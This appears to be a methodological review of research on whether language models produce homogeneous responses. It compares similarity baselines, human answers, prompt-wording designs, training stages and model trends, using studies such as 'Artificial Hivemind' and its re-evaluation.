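Schaeffer and colleagues measured this level in responses the original authors had shared with them, which came from 43 open-weight models. They identified different ideas in two ways. For 50 prompts, software grouped the responses by embedding, and each group counted as an idea. For 15 prompts, a language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned each of 100 responses per prompt to one core idea.

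| Two responses to the same prompt with different ideas | Median similarity | Pairs above 0.7 | Pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ideas from embedding groups, 50 prompts | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| ideas from a language model's labels, 15 prompts | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |

The labels are the better evidence, because the first method uses the same embeddings to define the groups and to measure the similarity between them. But the result depends on how fine the labels are. If "time is a river" and "time is a stream" count as different ideas, the comparison includes very similar responses and the reference level rises. On prompts where the researchers had to set the number of embedding groups, changing it from three to eight moved the median only from 0.715 to 0.728, so the number of groups probably doesn't matter much here.

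The reference level varies widely between prompts. Under the first method, the typical similarity of different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one prompt to 0.90 for another. A single threshold of 0.8 would be far above the level for the first prompt and below it for the second. A study should therefore estimate the level for each prompt and compare that prompt's responses with it before averaging over prompts.

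Cosine similarity is also a modest guide to whether two responses share an idea. A random pair labeled as having the same idea has a higher similarity than a random pair labeled as having different ideas about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

An effect remains after this stricter comparison. The original paper reports that 61.2 percent of same-prompt pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with the 20 and 32 percent they get from their two methods, so the original rate is 3.1 times the first figure and 1.9 times the second.

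That ratio is uncertain because its two sides differ in more than ideas. The 61.2 percent is for pairs from the same model. The different-idea pairs come from a pool in which only about 2 percent of all pairs share a model, and responses from different models are generally less alike. The 61.2 percent also comes from a run at temperature 2 with *min-p* sampling, which here discards every token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. The original text describes the figure as a share of response pairs, but the matching chart for ordinary sampling groups queries by their average similarity. If the 61.2 percent is also a share of queries, it should be compared with the share of prompts whose typical different-idea similarity exceeds 0.8. That share was 11 of 50 by the first method and 1 of 15 by the second, which would make the gap larger than published.

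Even in a perfectly matched comparison, responses would usually be more similar than the different-idea level, because that level describes a pool in which no two responses share an idea. Hardly any group of people would produce such a pool. If three of ten friends suggest Lisbon for a weekend and the other seven each name a different city, their answers will be more alike on average than ten answers that all name different cities, but few people would call the friends a hivemind. Exceeding the different-idea level therefore shows that ideas repeat, but not that they repeat more than they should.

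The margin is already small for the claim that different models converge. The original averages for pairs of models run from 0.71 to 0.82, so responses from the least similar models are about as close as responses with different ideas. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and only some of the same prompts, but it supports convergence between models much less than the comparison with 0.11 does.

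### Models among the most similar responses

Jiang and colleagues interpreted their count of about 8 models against a reference level of 1, which is what they would expect if the models' responses didn't overlap at all. Schaeffer and colleagues added the opposite extreme. If it made no difference which model wrote a response, 50 responses drawn at random from the 1,250 would come from

$$25\left[1 - \binom{1200}{50} \Big/ \binom{1250}{50}\right] \approx 21.9$$

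models on average. The fraction in the brackets is the chance that a particular model has none of its 50 responses in the draw, about 12.5 percent.

They call this figure a heuristic because the 50 most similar responses aren't a random draw. But the figure is exact if the 25 models have identical distributions. A researcher could then shuffle the model names among the responses without changing anything, so any 50 responses selected by their text alone would come from 21.9 models on average (if ties are broken at random). A count of 8 therefore shows that the models aren't interchangeable.

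The number of models among the 50 most similar responses doesn't show how far the models have converged, because independent models would also share favourites by chance. Suppose each of 25 models always uses one favourite idea, picked independently from ten equally good ones. On average, about 5 models will share the most popular idea, or about 8 if there are only five good ideas to pick from. If those models also word the idea indistinguishably, they could all appear among the 50 most similar responses. So a count of 8 would be unremarkable for a query with five good answers and surprising for one with hundreds.

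Identical responses raise the same problem. In the original paper's example, two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that people would also give identical answers if asked to complete "as busy as a". Two responses are much less likely to match by chance on nine words than on one, so the motto is better evidence than that reply suggests. But both models come from the same developer, and one example doesn't show how often such matches occur.

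### One dominant metaphor

The original paper's main illustration is a chart of 1,250 responses to the prompt for a metaphor about time. Their embeddings, reduced to two dimensions, form two groups, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

A chart like this can hide most of the differences between responses. In the 43-model collection, the two dimensions retain only 18 to 19 percent of the variance. Counting clusters in the full embeddings avoids that loss, but the count depends heavily on the method. Schaeffer and colleagues tried three methods on their own 750 responses and on samples of 750 from the original paper's responses. The methods found 31, 11 and 14 clusters in their own responses, and 16 to 18, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3 in the samples. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that nearly every method and setting finds more than two clusters in the full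 collections, but the equal-sized samples make this weaker evidence than it seems. Clusters in an embedding also needn't correspond to ideas.

Reading the responses gives a clearer answer. Claude Fable 5 recorded everything each response compared time to, so one response can count in several rows.

| Time compared to | New responses (750 from 15 models) | Original authors' responses (2,150 from 43 models) |
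|---|---|---|
| a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| a sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| a thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| a weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| different comparisons in total | 37 | 144 |

In both collections, the river is by far the most common metaphor, followed by many uncommon ones. The labels seem reliable enough for this conclusion. A separate instance of the same model, given only the text, labelled 100 responses from each collection. The main comparison it identified in each response matched the earlier label for all 100 of the new responses and 96 of the original ones. Two instances of one model can make the same mistakes, and people labelled only 15 responses, but river metaphors are easy to recognise.

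The rarer comparisons are less widespread than the totals suggest. In the new collection, 132 responses offered a list of metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. In the original collection, 66 of the 144 comparisons appeared only in the brainstorming of a single model. Among responses that made just one comparison, the river's share was 85 percent in the new collection and 92 percent in the original one. The correction therefore makes the models look more concentrated on this prompt than the original description did. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that description, but they don't dispute that the responses are concentrated.

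Their argument that a different prompt could bring out these uncommon metaphors works only if each model has a tail of them. The lists came from only five of the fifteen models, and nobody has checked whether the other ten have one.

"Time" is also an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 100 responses on each of their twelve topics, and the most common idea made up an average of 68 percent of the responses on time. Only "change" was more concentrated, at 72 percent. For nature, beauty, hope, food and silence, the share was between 23 and 24 percent. Readers who know only the river example will overestimate how repetitive models are on other topics.

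Even if 90 percent of responses describe time as a river, that share needs to be compared with how often people do the same. People have used this metaphor since antiquity, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the models could be reproducing a human habit. If 90 percent of people would also choose the river, the models would be unoriginal, but their responses would be no more uniform than people's.

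### Changes to the original paper

The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it. It still reports the figures of 79 percent, 0.71 to 0.82 and about 8 models, but Jiang and colleagues now call the similarity of randomly paired responses "only a reference for the similarity scale" and say it isn't a matched baseline for convergence on the same prompt. They thereby concede the main objection to that comparison.

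The caption of the metaphor chart has also changed. According to the re-evaluation, it used to say that the responses "form just two primary clusters". It now describes two visually prominent regions in the two-dimensional projection. The body of the paper still refers to "two primary visual clusters", so the revision limits the claim to what is visible in the chart but does not adopt the finding of one dominant metaphor.

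The third change concerns what to do about homogeneity. In the quoted version, Jiang and colleagues called for "more generalizable solutions" at the level of model training, after min-p sampling had left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure doesn't rule out others, and that Jiang and colleagues tested no change to training. They also cite an earlier reanalysis, by Schaeffer and two others, of human ratings collected by min-p's developers. It showed no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling, so min-p may have been a poor test. Schaeffer and colleagues' rephrasing experiment, described earlier, showed that prompts can raise measured diversity. Jiang and colleagues now describe sampling methods as an important part of the solution and training as another part, which has the advantage that users don't have to configure anything.

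These changes answer several of the criticisms, but the main text of the revised paper doesn't mention the re-evaluation or explain why the wording changed. The revision isn't a public reply, and it doesn't make clear whether the original authors accept the different-idea level as a better comparison. They shared their model responses with their critics, which made much of the re-evaluation possible.

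### Human answers

Supporting the claim that models narrow human thought requires comparing their responses with what people would have written. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, but these are ratings of model responses, so they don't show how varied people's own answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also lack human answers, which they list as a limitation of their study. They ran a small pilot with paid online participants on three prompts, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

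*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* avoids this problem by using existing human answers from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote for training chat models. For 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, it compares about three human answers per prompt with 50 responses from each of 23 open-weight models.

The fairest comparison is of the similarity between different models with the similarity between different people. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for different people, a gap of 0.093. The 95 percent interval for the gap is 0.078 to 0.108 when the analysis resamples prompts, and 0.055 to 0.126 when it also resamples languages. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. All eight exceptions involved one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than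 English.

The larger gap of 0.20 mentioned earlier is between repeated responses from one model and answers from different people. The human figure includes differences between people as well as variation within each person, so the gap isn't evidence that a model repeats itself more than a person would. Testing that would require asking one person the same question 50 times and getting independent answers, which isn't possible. The comparison does make sense for the study's stated purpose, which concerns someone who used to hear from many people and now asks one model, a less varied source.

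With only three human answers per prompt, the human average is noisy, though not biased. Length is a more serious concern because, as described earlier, it can raise similarity scores. The model responses averaged 2,337 characters and the human answers 585. When the study cut all texts to 500 characters and used another embedding model, the similarity gap between responses from one model and answers from different people fell only from 0.143 to 0.134. But the study didn't repeat this check for responses from different models, where the gap is smaller. The cut also shortened 80 percent of the model responses and only 38 percent of the human answers, so the check mostly compares the openings of model responses with complete human answers.

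Basque was the only language in which different people's answers were more alike than different models' responses. The models translate into Basque worse than into most of the other languages, and across the study the gap between a model and people tended to be larger where the model translated better. This association remained after the study excluded cases in which a model often answered in the wrong language. Low similarity can come from poor text, so researchers who find a model more varied than people should read some of its responses before calling it creative.

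The results cover open-weight models only, and ten of the thirteen languages are European. Five of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the compared text included that reasoning. Some of the volunteers may have used a chatbot, which would probably make the human answers too similar to one another and the measured gap smaller than the true one. The human comparison is still the best evidence here that models are more alike than people, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

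The three studies used the same embedding model for their main results, so their figures can share a table.

| Two responses | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| different prompts | 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| same prompt, different people | 0.66 | *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* |
| same prompt, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| same prompt, different models | 0.75 | *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* |
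| same prompt, different models | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| same prompt, same model | 0.81 (metaphors) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| same prompt, same model | 0.86 | *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* |

People's answers are less alike than model responses that express different ideas. This may be because models share habits of tone, length and layout that make their responses similar even when the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their reference level would include such a shared style. The level would therefore overestimate the similarity caused by the prompt alone and hide some of the convergence. But the two studies also used different prompts, and the level varies so much from prompt to prompt that the choice of prompts could easily explain a difference of 0.05.

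### Which reference level to use

Human answers to the same prompts are the best comparison for any claim about models and human culture, because no other comparison can show whether a habit is specific to models or shared by people in general. The people should resemble the users in question and receive the same instructions about length and format as the models.

To test the narrower claim that different models have the same preferences, a researcher can simulate models whose preferences are independent. Suppose two models choose among the same four cities, and each names its favourite 70 percent of the time and each of the other three 10 percent of the time. If both favour Lisbon, their answers match 52 percent of the time. To find the reference level, the researcher keeps each model's percentages but randomly reassigns them to the four cities many times. The simulated models match 25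 percent of the time on average, so a match rate of 52 percent suggests a shared preference.

The simulated level of agreement depends on which answers the researcher considers possible. If she lists ten cities instead of four, it falls to 10 percent, and the same two models appear to have converged more. The simulation also gives every city an equal chance of being a model's favourite. If most people would choose Lisbon, two models trained independently on human writing would probably both favour it. A more realistic simulation would weight each city by its popularity among people, but that requires human answers again, so simulation ranks second.

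Responses with different ideas rank third. They require only labeling responses the study already has, and they show how much similarity to expect on a given prompt when the content differs. This helps interpret a cosine score, but once the responses are labeled, the share with the most common idea is easier to understand and doesn't depend on an embedding. Responses to unrelated prompts rank last because they mark only the bottom of the scale.

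Comparing models with humans on a single prompt requires many more people than the three per prompt in the multilingual study. Even if all three gave the same answer, the share of people in general who would give it would remain almost unknown. If 60 out of 100 people compared time to a river, the 95 percent interval for the human share would run from about 50 to 70 percent. That would be enough to show that the 80.5 percent in the new model responses is higher than the human share, at least for those fifteen models.

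## Testing whether different prompts and models converge

A reference level can show that responses are unusually alike, but not whether the cause is the model, the question or the particular wording. Finding the cause requires varying the models, questions, wordings and samples in one study.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every model answers every wording of every question several times. This doesn't have to take more responses than an ordinary study. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses to one wording of each of 100 queries. They could instead have collected ten responses to each of five wordings per query, which would also have shown how much the wording mattered. The extra work would have been writing and screening 400 paraphrases.

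The analysis compares only responses to the same question, using the four averages described earlier (same or different model, same or different wording). A study with one wording has only two of these averages, which makes differences between models harder to interpret. In the invented figures from earlier, the gap between models under a single wording is 0.14. Of that, 0.11 holds across wordings and 0.03 is the interaction between model and wording. Most of the comparisons between models described below can't separate these two parts.

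For a single model, the within-prompt spread and the across-wording component can each be low or high. Four imaginary models that recommend a city for a weekend show the combinations:

| Model's answers | Within-prompt spread ($W$) | Across-wording component ($C-W$) |
|---|---|---|
| always Lisbon | 0 | 0 |
| one fixed city for each wording (Model B) | 0 | 1 |
| four cities at random under every wording (Model A) | 0.75 | 0 |
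| two cities at random, a different pair for each wording | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the first model has a fixed answer. Model B's answer is determined by the wording, so a user who never rephrases the question won't notice that the answer can change. Model A gives varied answers however the question is worded. The last model also gives varied answers, but a user has to both rephrase the question and repeat it to see all of them.

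The shortcuts described earlier can't identify all four patterns. Sampling one wording many times doesn't distinguish the first model from Model B, and because $C$ is 1 for both Model B and the last model, sampling each wording once doesn't distinguish them.

Real results fall between these extremes, so "low" needs a standard. The within-prompt spread is low relative to a reference level, such as the spread of human answers. The across-wording component is low only if the upper end of its confidence interval is small, since an interval that includes zero may also include large values. Classifying each question separately is also better than averaging across questions. If a model always answers Lisbon on half the questions and behaves like Model A on the other half, its averages will look like those of a model with moderate variety on every question. Low values on both measures are a fault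 only when the question has several good answers.

### Stable lists that change with the prompt

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gives an example that looks like Model B. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table showing how much each gene's activity differed between two experimental conditions, and asked for a ranked list of the top 20 genes. Each model answered each prompt ten times and gave nearly identical lists from run to run.

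Two of the prompts differed slightly in emphasis. Riasat compared the resulting lists with the Jaccard index, the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either. The index was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude. If each list had the full 20 genes, the two lists shared 17, 3 and 20 genes respectively. Someone who ran either prompt ten times in Gemini would think the list was settled, but 17 of its 20 genes would be different under the other prompt.

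It is less clear that Gemini made an error. One prompt stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, and a small difference can be highly significant. Riasat calls the prompts semantically equivalent but acknowledges that the change in emphasis may have altered the ranking criteria. Sorting the table by each criterion would show how many genes the two correct lists share. If they share three, Gemini followed its instructions and Claude did not. Either way, Claude's consistency doesn't show that it was accurate, because in a separate ranking task it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table.

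The experiment used only two prompts and one table, so it can't estimate the across-wording component for any of these models. But it shows why repeated runs aren't enough. All three models were almost perfectly stable within each prompt but differed widely when the prompt changed.

### What a population of users receives

Resampling one prompt measures how varied the responses would be if one user kept asking the same thing. Different users write different prompts, so the variety across their responses also depends on how they word their prompts and what they want.

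Suppose a researcher collects prompts from people planning a weekend away, some of whom want a cheap city and others a warm one. She draws several responses to each prompt and calculates three averages, with invented values here:

| Two responses to | Mean dissimilarity |
|---|---|
| the same prompt | 0.20 |
| prompts from two users who want the same thing | 0.26 |
| prompts from any two users | 0.43 |

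The last row is the pooled spread over users. Sampling contributes 0.20 of it, wording 0.06 and differences of intention 0.17. Resampling a single prompt would have found less than half of the total. The researcher should calculate the second average separately for each intention, then weight each result by the number of users with that intention. Averaging all the pairs together would give the most common intention too much weight, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users.

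The split between the effects of wording and of what users want depends on how the researcher groups the prompts. Any difference between the responses to "somewhere cheap" and "somewhere under €200" counts as an effect of wording if she treats the two prompts as the same intention, and as an effect of what users want if she treats them as different intentions. Two people who haven't seen the responses should do the grouping, and the researcher can report the split for both narrow and broad groups.

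Another option is to fix the intention in advance. The researcher gives every participant the same imaginary traveller, with a budget, dates and tastes, and asks for a prompt that would get this traveller a recommendation. Pictures or a table of facts work better than a written description, because participants would copy sentences from the text. Some participants will forget to mention the budget. Their prompts belong in this study, although a screen for paraphrases would reject them, because people do leave such things out. The result measures how much responses depend on the way people express a need, which is broader than sensitivity to paraphrase. A second group that writes prompts for its own trips would add differences in intention.

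Real prompts alone don't produce either measurement. Jiang and colleagues took 100 queries from real conversations, but each has a different subject and only one wording. They also kept only single messages of 15 to 200 characters and revised ambiguous ones for clarity. Both steps remove some of the differences between users' prompts. A long message explaining someone's circumstances would probably get a less generic response than a one-line request, so these queries may understate the variety that users receive.

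Jiang and colleagues report that paraphrases of the same query also lead to word-for-word overlaps between responses, and give examples in Appendix C.4 of their paper. This is evidence that the overlaps don't depend on one exact prompt, but it doesn't show that the across-wording component is small. Two product descriptions can share a stock opening and still recommend the product for different reasons. Also, fifty responses to each of two wordings make 2,500 pairs, so a search for shared phrases will usually find some. It would be more informative to compare the rate of such overlaps between wordings with the rate within one wording. If the two rates are about equal, the wording makes little difference to how often the phrases recur.

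### Sixty-four ways to ask about climate change

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) comes closest of these studies to a full crossed design. The researchers asked 29 models for a solution to climate change in 64 wordings and collected 50 responses from each model to each wording, or 92,800 in total. A language model extracted the solutions from each response, and the researchers sorted them into 48 topics using software and manual checking. They wanted to find out which topics models mention more or less often after *post-training*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

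For each topic, Peter and colleagues model the probability $p$ that a response mentions it as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{training}} + \gamma_{\text{family}} + \delta_{\text{wording}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the baseline for a model without post-training, $\beta$ is the effect of post-training (estimated separately for ordinary and larger models), $\gamma$ is the tendency of a model family such as Gemma or Llama, and $\delta$ is the effect of a prompt's wording. Variation among the 50 responses in a cell comes from sampling. The design therefore separates sampling, wording and model family, which few studies of homogeneity do.

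The equation has no interaction between wording and model, so it assumes that a wording shifts the log-odds of a topic equally in every model. Leaving the interaction out probably also makes the estimated effects of training look more certain than they are, because the 50 responses in a cell share any shift specific to that cell. The wordings also aren't all paraphrases, since some ask about adapting to climate change and others about resolving the climate crisis. Sea walls are a way to adapt but don't resolve the crisis, so $\delta$ includes a difference between questions. Comparing only wordings with the same goal would remove that difference.

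The paper also reports a diversity score for each cell, which is the average distance between all the solutions mentioned in its 50 responses. The score includes pairs of solutions from the same response, so it isn't quite the within-prompt spread. A model that always answers "solar power and reforestation" would score well above zero even though its responses never change.

### Agreement in lists of 25 answers

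Two models that give the same first answer may differ in what they would suggest next. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, test this with free listing, a method anthropologists use to map what people associate with a subject. They asked nine models for ranked lists of up to 25 answers to each of Jiang and colleagues' 100 queries. They used two prompt templates and up to three temperatures, and collected five lists under each condition.

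Software groups list entries that express the same concept and scores each concept's *salience*:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j:\, i \in j} \frac{L_j - R_{ij} + 1}{L_j}$$

$N$ is the number of lists, $L_j$ is the length of list $j$ and $R_{ij}$ is the rank of concept $i$ in that list. In a list of 25, a concept gets 1 for first place and 0.04 for last. A concept that comes first in half the lists and is missing from the rest scores 0.50, and one that always comes thirteenth scores 0.52, so the score doesn't distinguish a concept that sometimes comes first from one that always appears mid-list.

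Wigler and Tsfasman then compare the models' rankings with a measure of overlap that gives most weight to the top places. They divide it by the average overlap after randomly reassigning concepts among the models, so a ratio above 1 means more agreement than chance. The ratio was above 1 for 93 of the 100 queries. It averaged 6.5 for the 24 queries they classify as narrowest, such as requests for a paraphrase, but only 1.09 for the 13 widest. This difference is partly a result of their formula for width, which counts low overlap between models as a sign of a wide question.

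Metaphors about time, the best-known example of convergence, are among the questions with the widest range of answers. The river dominates when models are asked for a single metaphor, but their answers overlap little when they are asked for 25. This suggests that models can produce other metaphors on request, but a user who asks for one will rarely see them. As with the requests for several names described earlier, the entries in a list don't form a cell, so their number can't replace the within-prompt spread.

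The second template includes instructions to reason and to go beyond first instincts, which amount to a request for originality, so comparing the two templates doesn't test the effect of paraphrase. For 65 of the 100 queries, more than half of the concepts produced with the second template were absent from the first template's lists. But a second batch of lists from the first template would also contain some new concepts, and the share of new concepts in that batch is the right baseline. The main analysis also doesn't measure how much of each model's variety comes from sampling, temperature and template, although the data would allow it.

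In a smaller test, Wigler and Tsfasman took six queries and removed words that the models tended to repeat. The models then repeated less of the prompt's vocabulary in all six cases, but agreement between models fell in three and rose in three. Words supplied by the prompt can therefore make models look more alike than they are, or hide agreement between them. Six queries are too few to estimate which happens more often.

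When each model was given one of five detailed personalities, software could also identify the model from its concepts 88 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by guessing. The models could still share the same most common answer. For example, two models that both usually recommend Lisbon would be easy to tell apart if one's second choice was always Ghent and the other's was always Seville.

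### Similar responses and shared mistakes

Similar models may fail together, which would keep one from catching another's errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, test whether similarity in open-ended responses predicts shared failures. They used up to 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 prompts, and measured the distance between models in two ways.

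The first is embedding distance, which ranged from 0.159 to 0.388 across the 703 pairs of models. The second is based on compression. If $C(x)$ is the size of text $x$ after compression and $xy$ is the two texts joined together (so $C$ isn't the dissimilarity between wordings here), the distance is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

If two texts compress to 100 bytes each and to 150 bytes together, their compression distance is 0.5. The more patterns they share, the fewer bytes the second adds to the first, and the smaller the distance. Because this distance also depends on which characters the texts contain, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the bytes in each response, recalculated the distance, and kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled versions didn't explain.

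They then measured how much more often than chance two models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. After controlling for the models' ability, embedding distance was almost unrelated to these shared errors, with a rank correlation of −0.02 (95 percent interval −0.11 to 0.07). The adjusted compression distance did predict them, with a correlation of −0.22 (−0.31 to −0.12) after controlling for ability and embedding distance, and the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. The relationship is modest, but it suggests that a high average similarity between models' essays and metaphors is weak evidence that the models make the same mistakes.

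Neither distance is a pure difference between models, because each also contains the models' own sampling spread. A model with very varied responses is therefore far from every other model. For embeddings of length 1, the remedy is the same subtraction as for wordings. If $D_{ij}$ is the mean dissimilarity between responses from models $i$ and $j$, then

$$D_{ij} - \frac{W_i + W_j}{2}$$

is the part that comes from the difference between their average responses. Tieman and Markou examine variation within models separately but don't subtract it from these distances. Each prompt also has one wording, so even the corrected figure would include the interaction.

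### When convergence appears in training

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) ask where in training the similarity comes from. They use two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, in two sizes each. Both families have three stages of post-training. The model learns first from example instructions and answers, then from pairs of answers that a person or model has ranked, and finally from rewards for answers that software can check.

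After each of three training stages, Fortier and colleagues drew 50 responses to each of Jiang and colleagues' 100 queries. Most queries already had an average similarity above 0.7 after the first stage, and the two later stages raised it only a little. The queries with the most similar responses were largely the same after every stage. Because the queries and sampling settings stayed the same, this part of the study separates the effect of training stage from that of sampling quite well, though for only one wording of each query.

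*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* measures how far apart the responses of the same two families are. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after the first stage to 0.172 after the second and 0.164 after the third. Each model is already repetitive after the first stage, but the distance between the two families falls by about a third in the second. Some of this fall may occur because each model's own spread decreases further.

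Fortier and colleagues argue that the convergence was present before post-training. They took a Llama model that had not been post-trained, trained it on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, and asked it for metaphors on five other topics. For most topics, it clearly preferred one comparison, although none of the training examples had used it. Adding one example with the preferred comparison raised its share to between 48 and 92 percent of responses, depending on the topic. One example with an implausible comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had no lasting effect. They conclude that this kind of training amplifies convergence but can't introduce it. Their follow-up weakens the claim that training can't introduce convergence, because five to seven copies of the implausible metaphor, less than 1 percent of the training examples, were enough to teach it to the model.

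They also directly tested models without post-training, using three prompt set-ups: a bare sentence to complete, the same task after a list of three familiar metaphors, and one that began with a cheerful phrase typical of a chat assistant. With the bare sentence, Llama's metaphors for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. With the assistant phrase, 87 percent of them compared time to a river, while 85 percent of OLMo's and 76 percent of Qwen's compared it to a thief. The three models didn't all converge on the same metaphor for time, but they did on other topics, describing doubt as a shadow and language as a bridge.

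These results show that the models can converge without post-training, but the prompt strongly affects whether they do. A list of familiar metaphors is close to a request for another familiar one, and when Fortier and colleagues replaced the examples with nature-themed ones, the answers shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. The assistant phrase is better evidence because it doesn't suggest any content. Still, the comparison between models with and without post-training also changes the prompt set-up. Running every version of a model under all three set-ups would separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

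### Models from 2024 to 2026

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* also compares models released between 2024 and 2026, one per year from each of five open families. It collects 30 responses per model to each of 279 prompts and measures the distance between responses in 25 ways, from meaning to punctuation. The distance between responses from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures, falling on 17 of them. The distance between responses from different models changed significantly on 21, rising on 14 of them. The paper concludes that responses from the same model have become more alike over time, but responses from different models have not.

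The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The second depends on which measures matter, because a count gives a closing phrase as much weight as the meaning of the whole response. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between models changed as follows:

| Measure | Change in distance between models |
|---|---|
| embedding of the whole response | −10% |
| matching of individual sentences by meaning | +10% |
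| shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | +3% |
| use of lists | −40% |
| response length | +32% |
| opening phrases | +85% |
| closing phrases | +169% |

The largest increases are in habits of presentation. The two measures disagree about meaning. In the paper's test with human raters, sentence matching followed people's judgments of meaning more closely than whole-response embeddings did, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.42 over 90 pairs of responses. This favours the sentence-matching result, that models are moving apart, but with only 90 pairs, the size of the difference between the correlations is quite uncertain.

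The 10 percent fall in embedding distance could occur without models converging. For example, if the distance within models falls from 0.12 to 0.09 and the distance between them falls from 0.20 to 0.18, subtracting the first from the second shows that the difference between models has risen from 0.08 to 0.09. The responses are closer together only because each model varies less around its own average. The paper analyses the two distances separately, so this calculation is possible for every measure based on a suitable squared distance.

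The trend comes from only five model families, which give ten pairs per year. The paper's confidence intervals are based on resampling prompts but not models, so they don't show how much the result would change with other families. Model size and architecture also varied between releases. Each query again had only one wording, so if newer models react more strongly to phrasing, each in its own way, the distance between them could grow even if the differences that hold across wordings did not.
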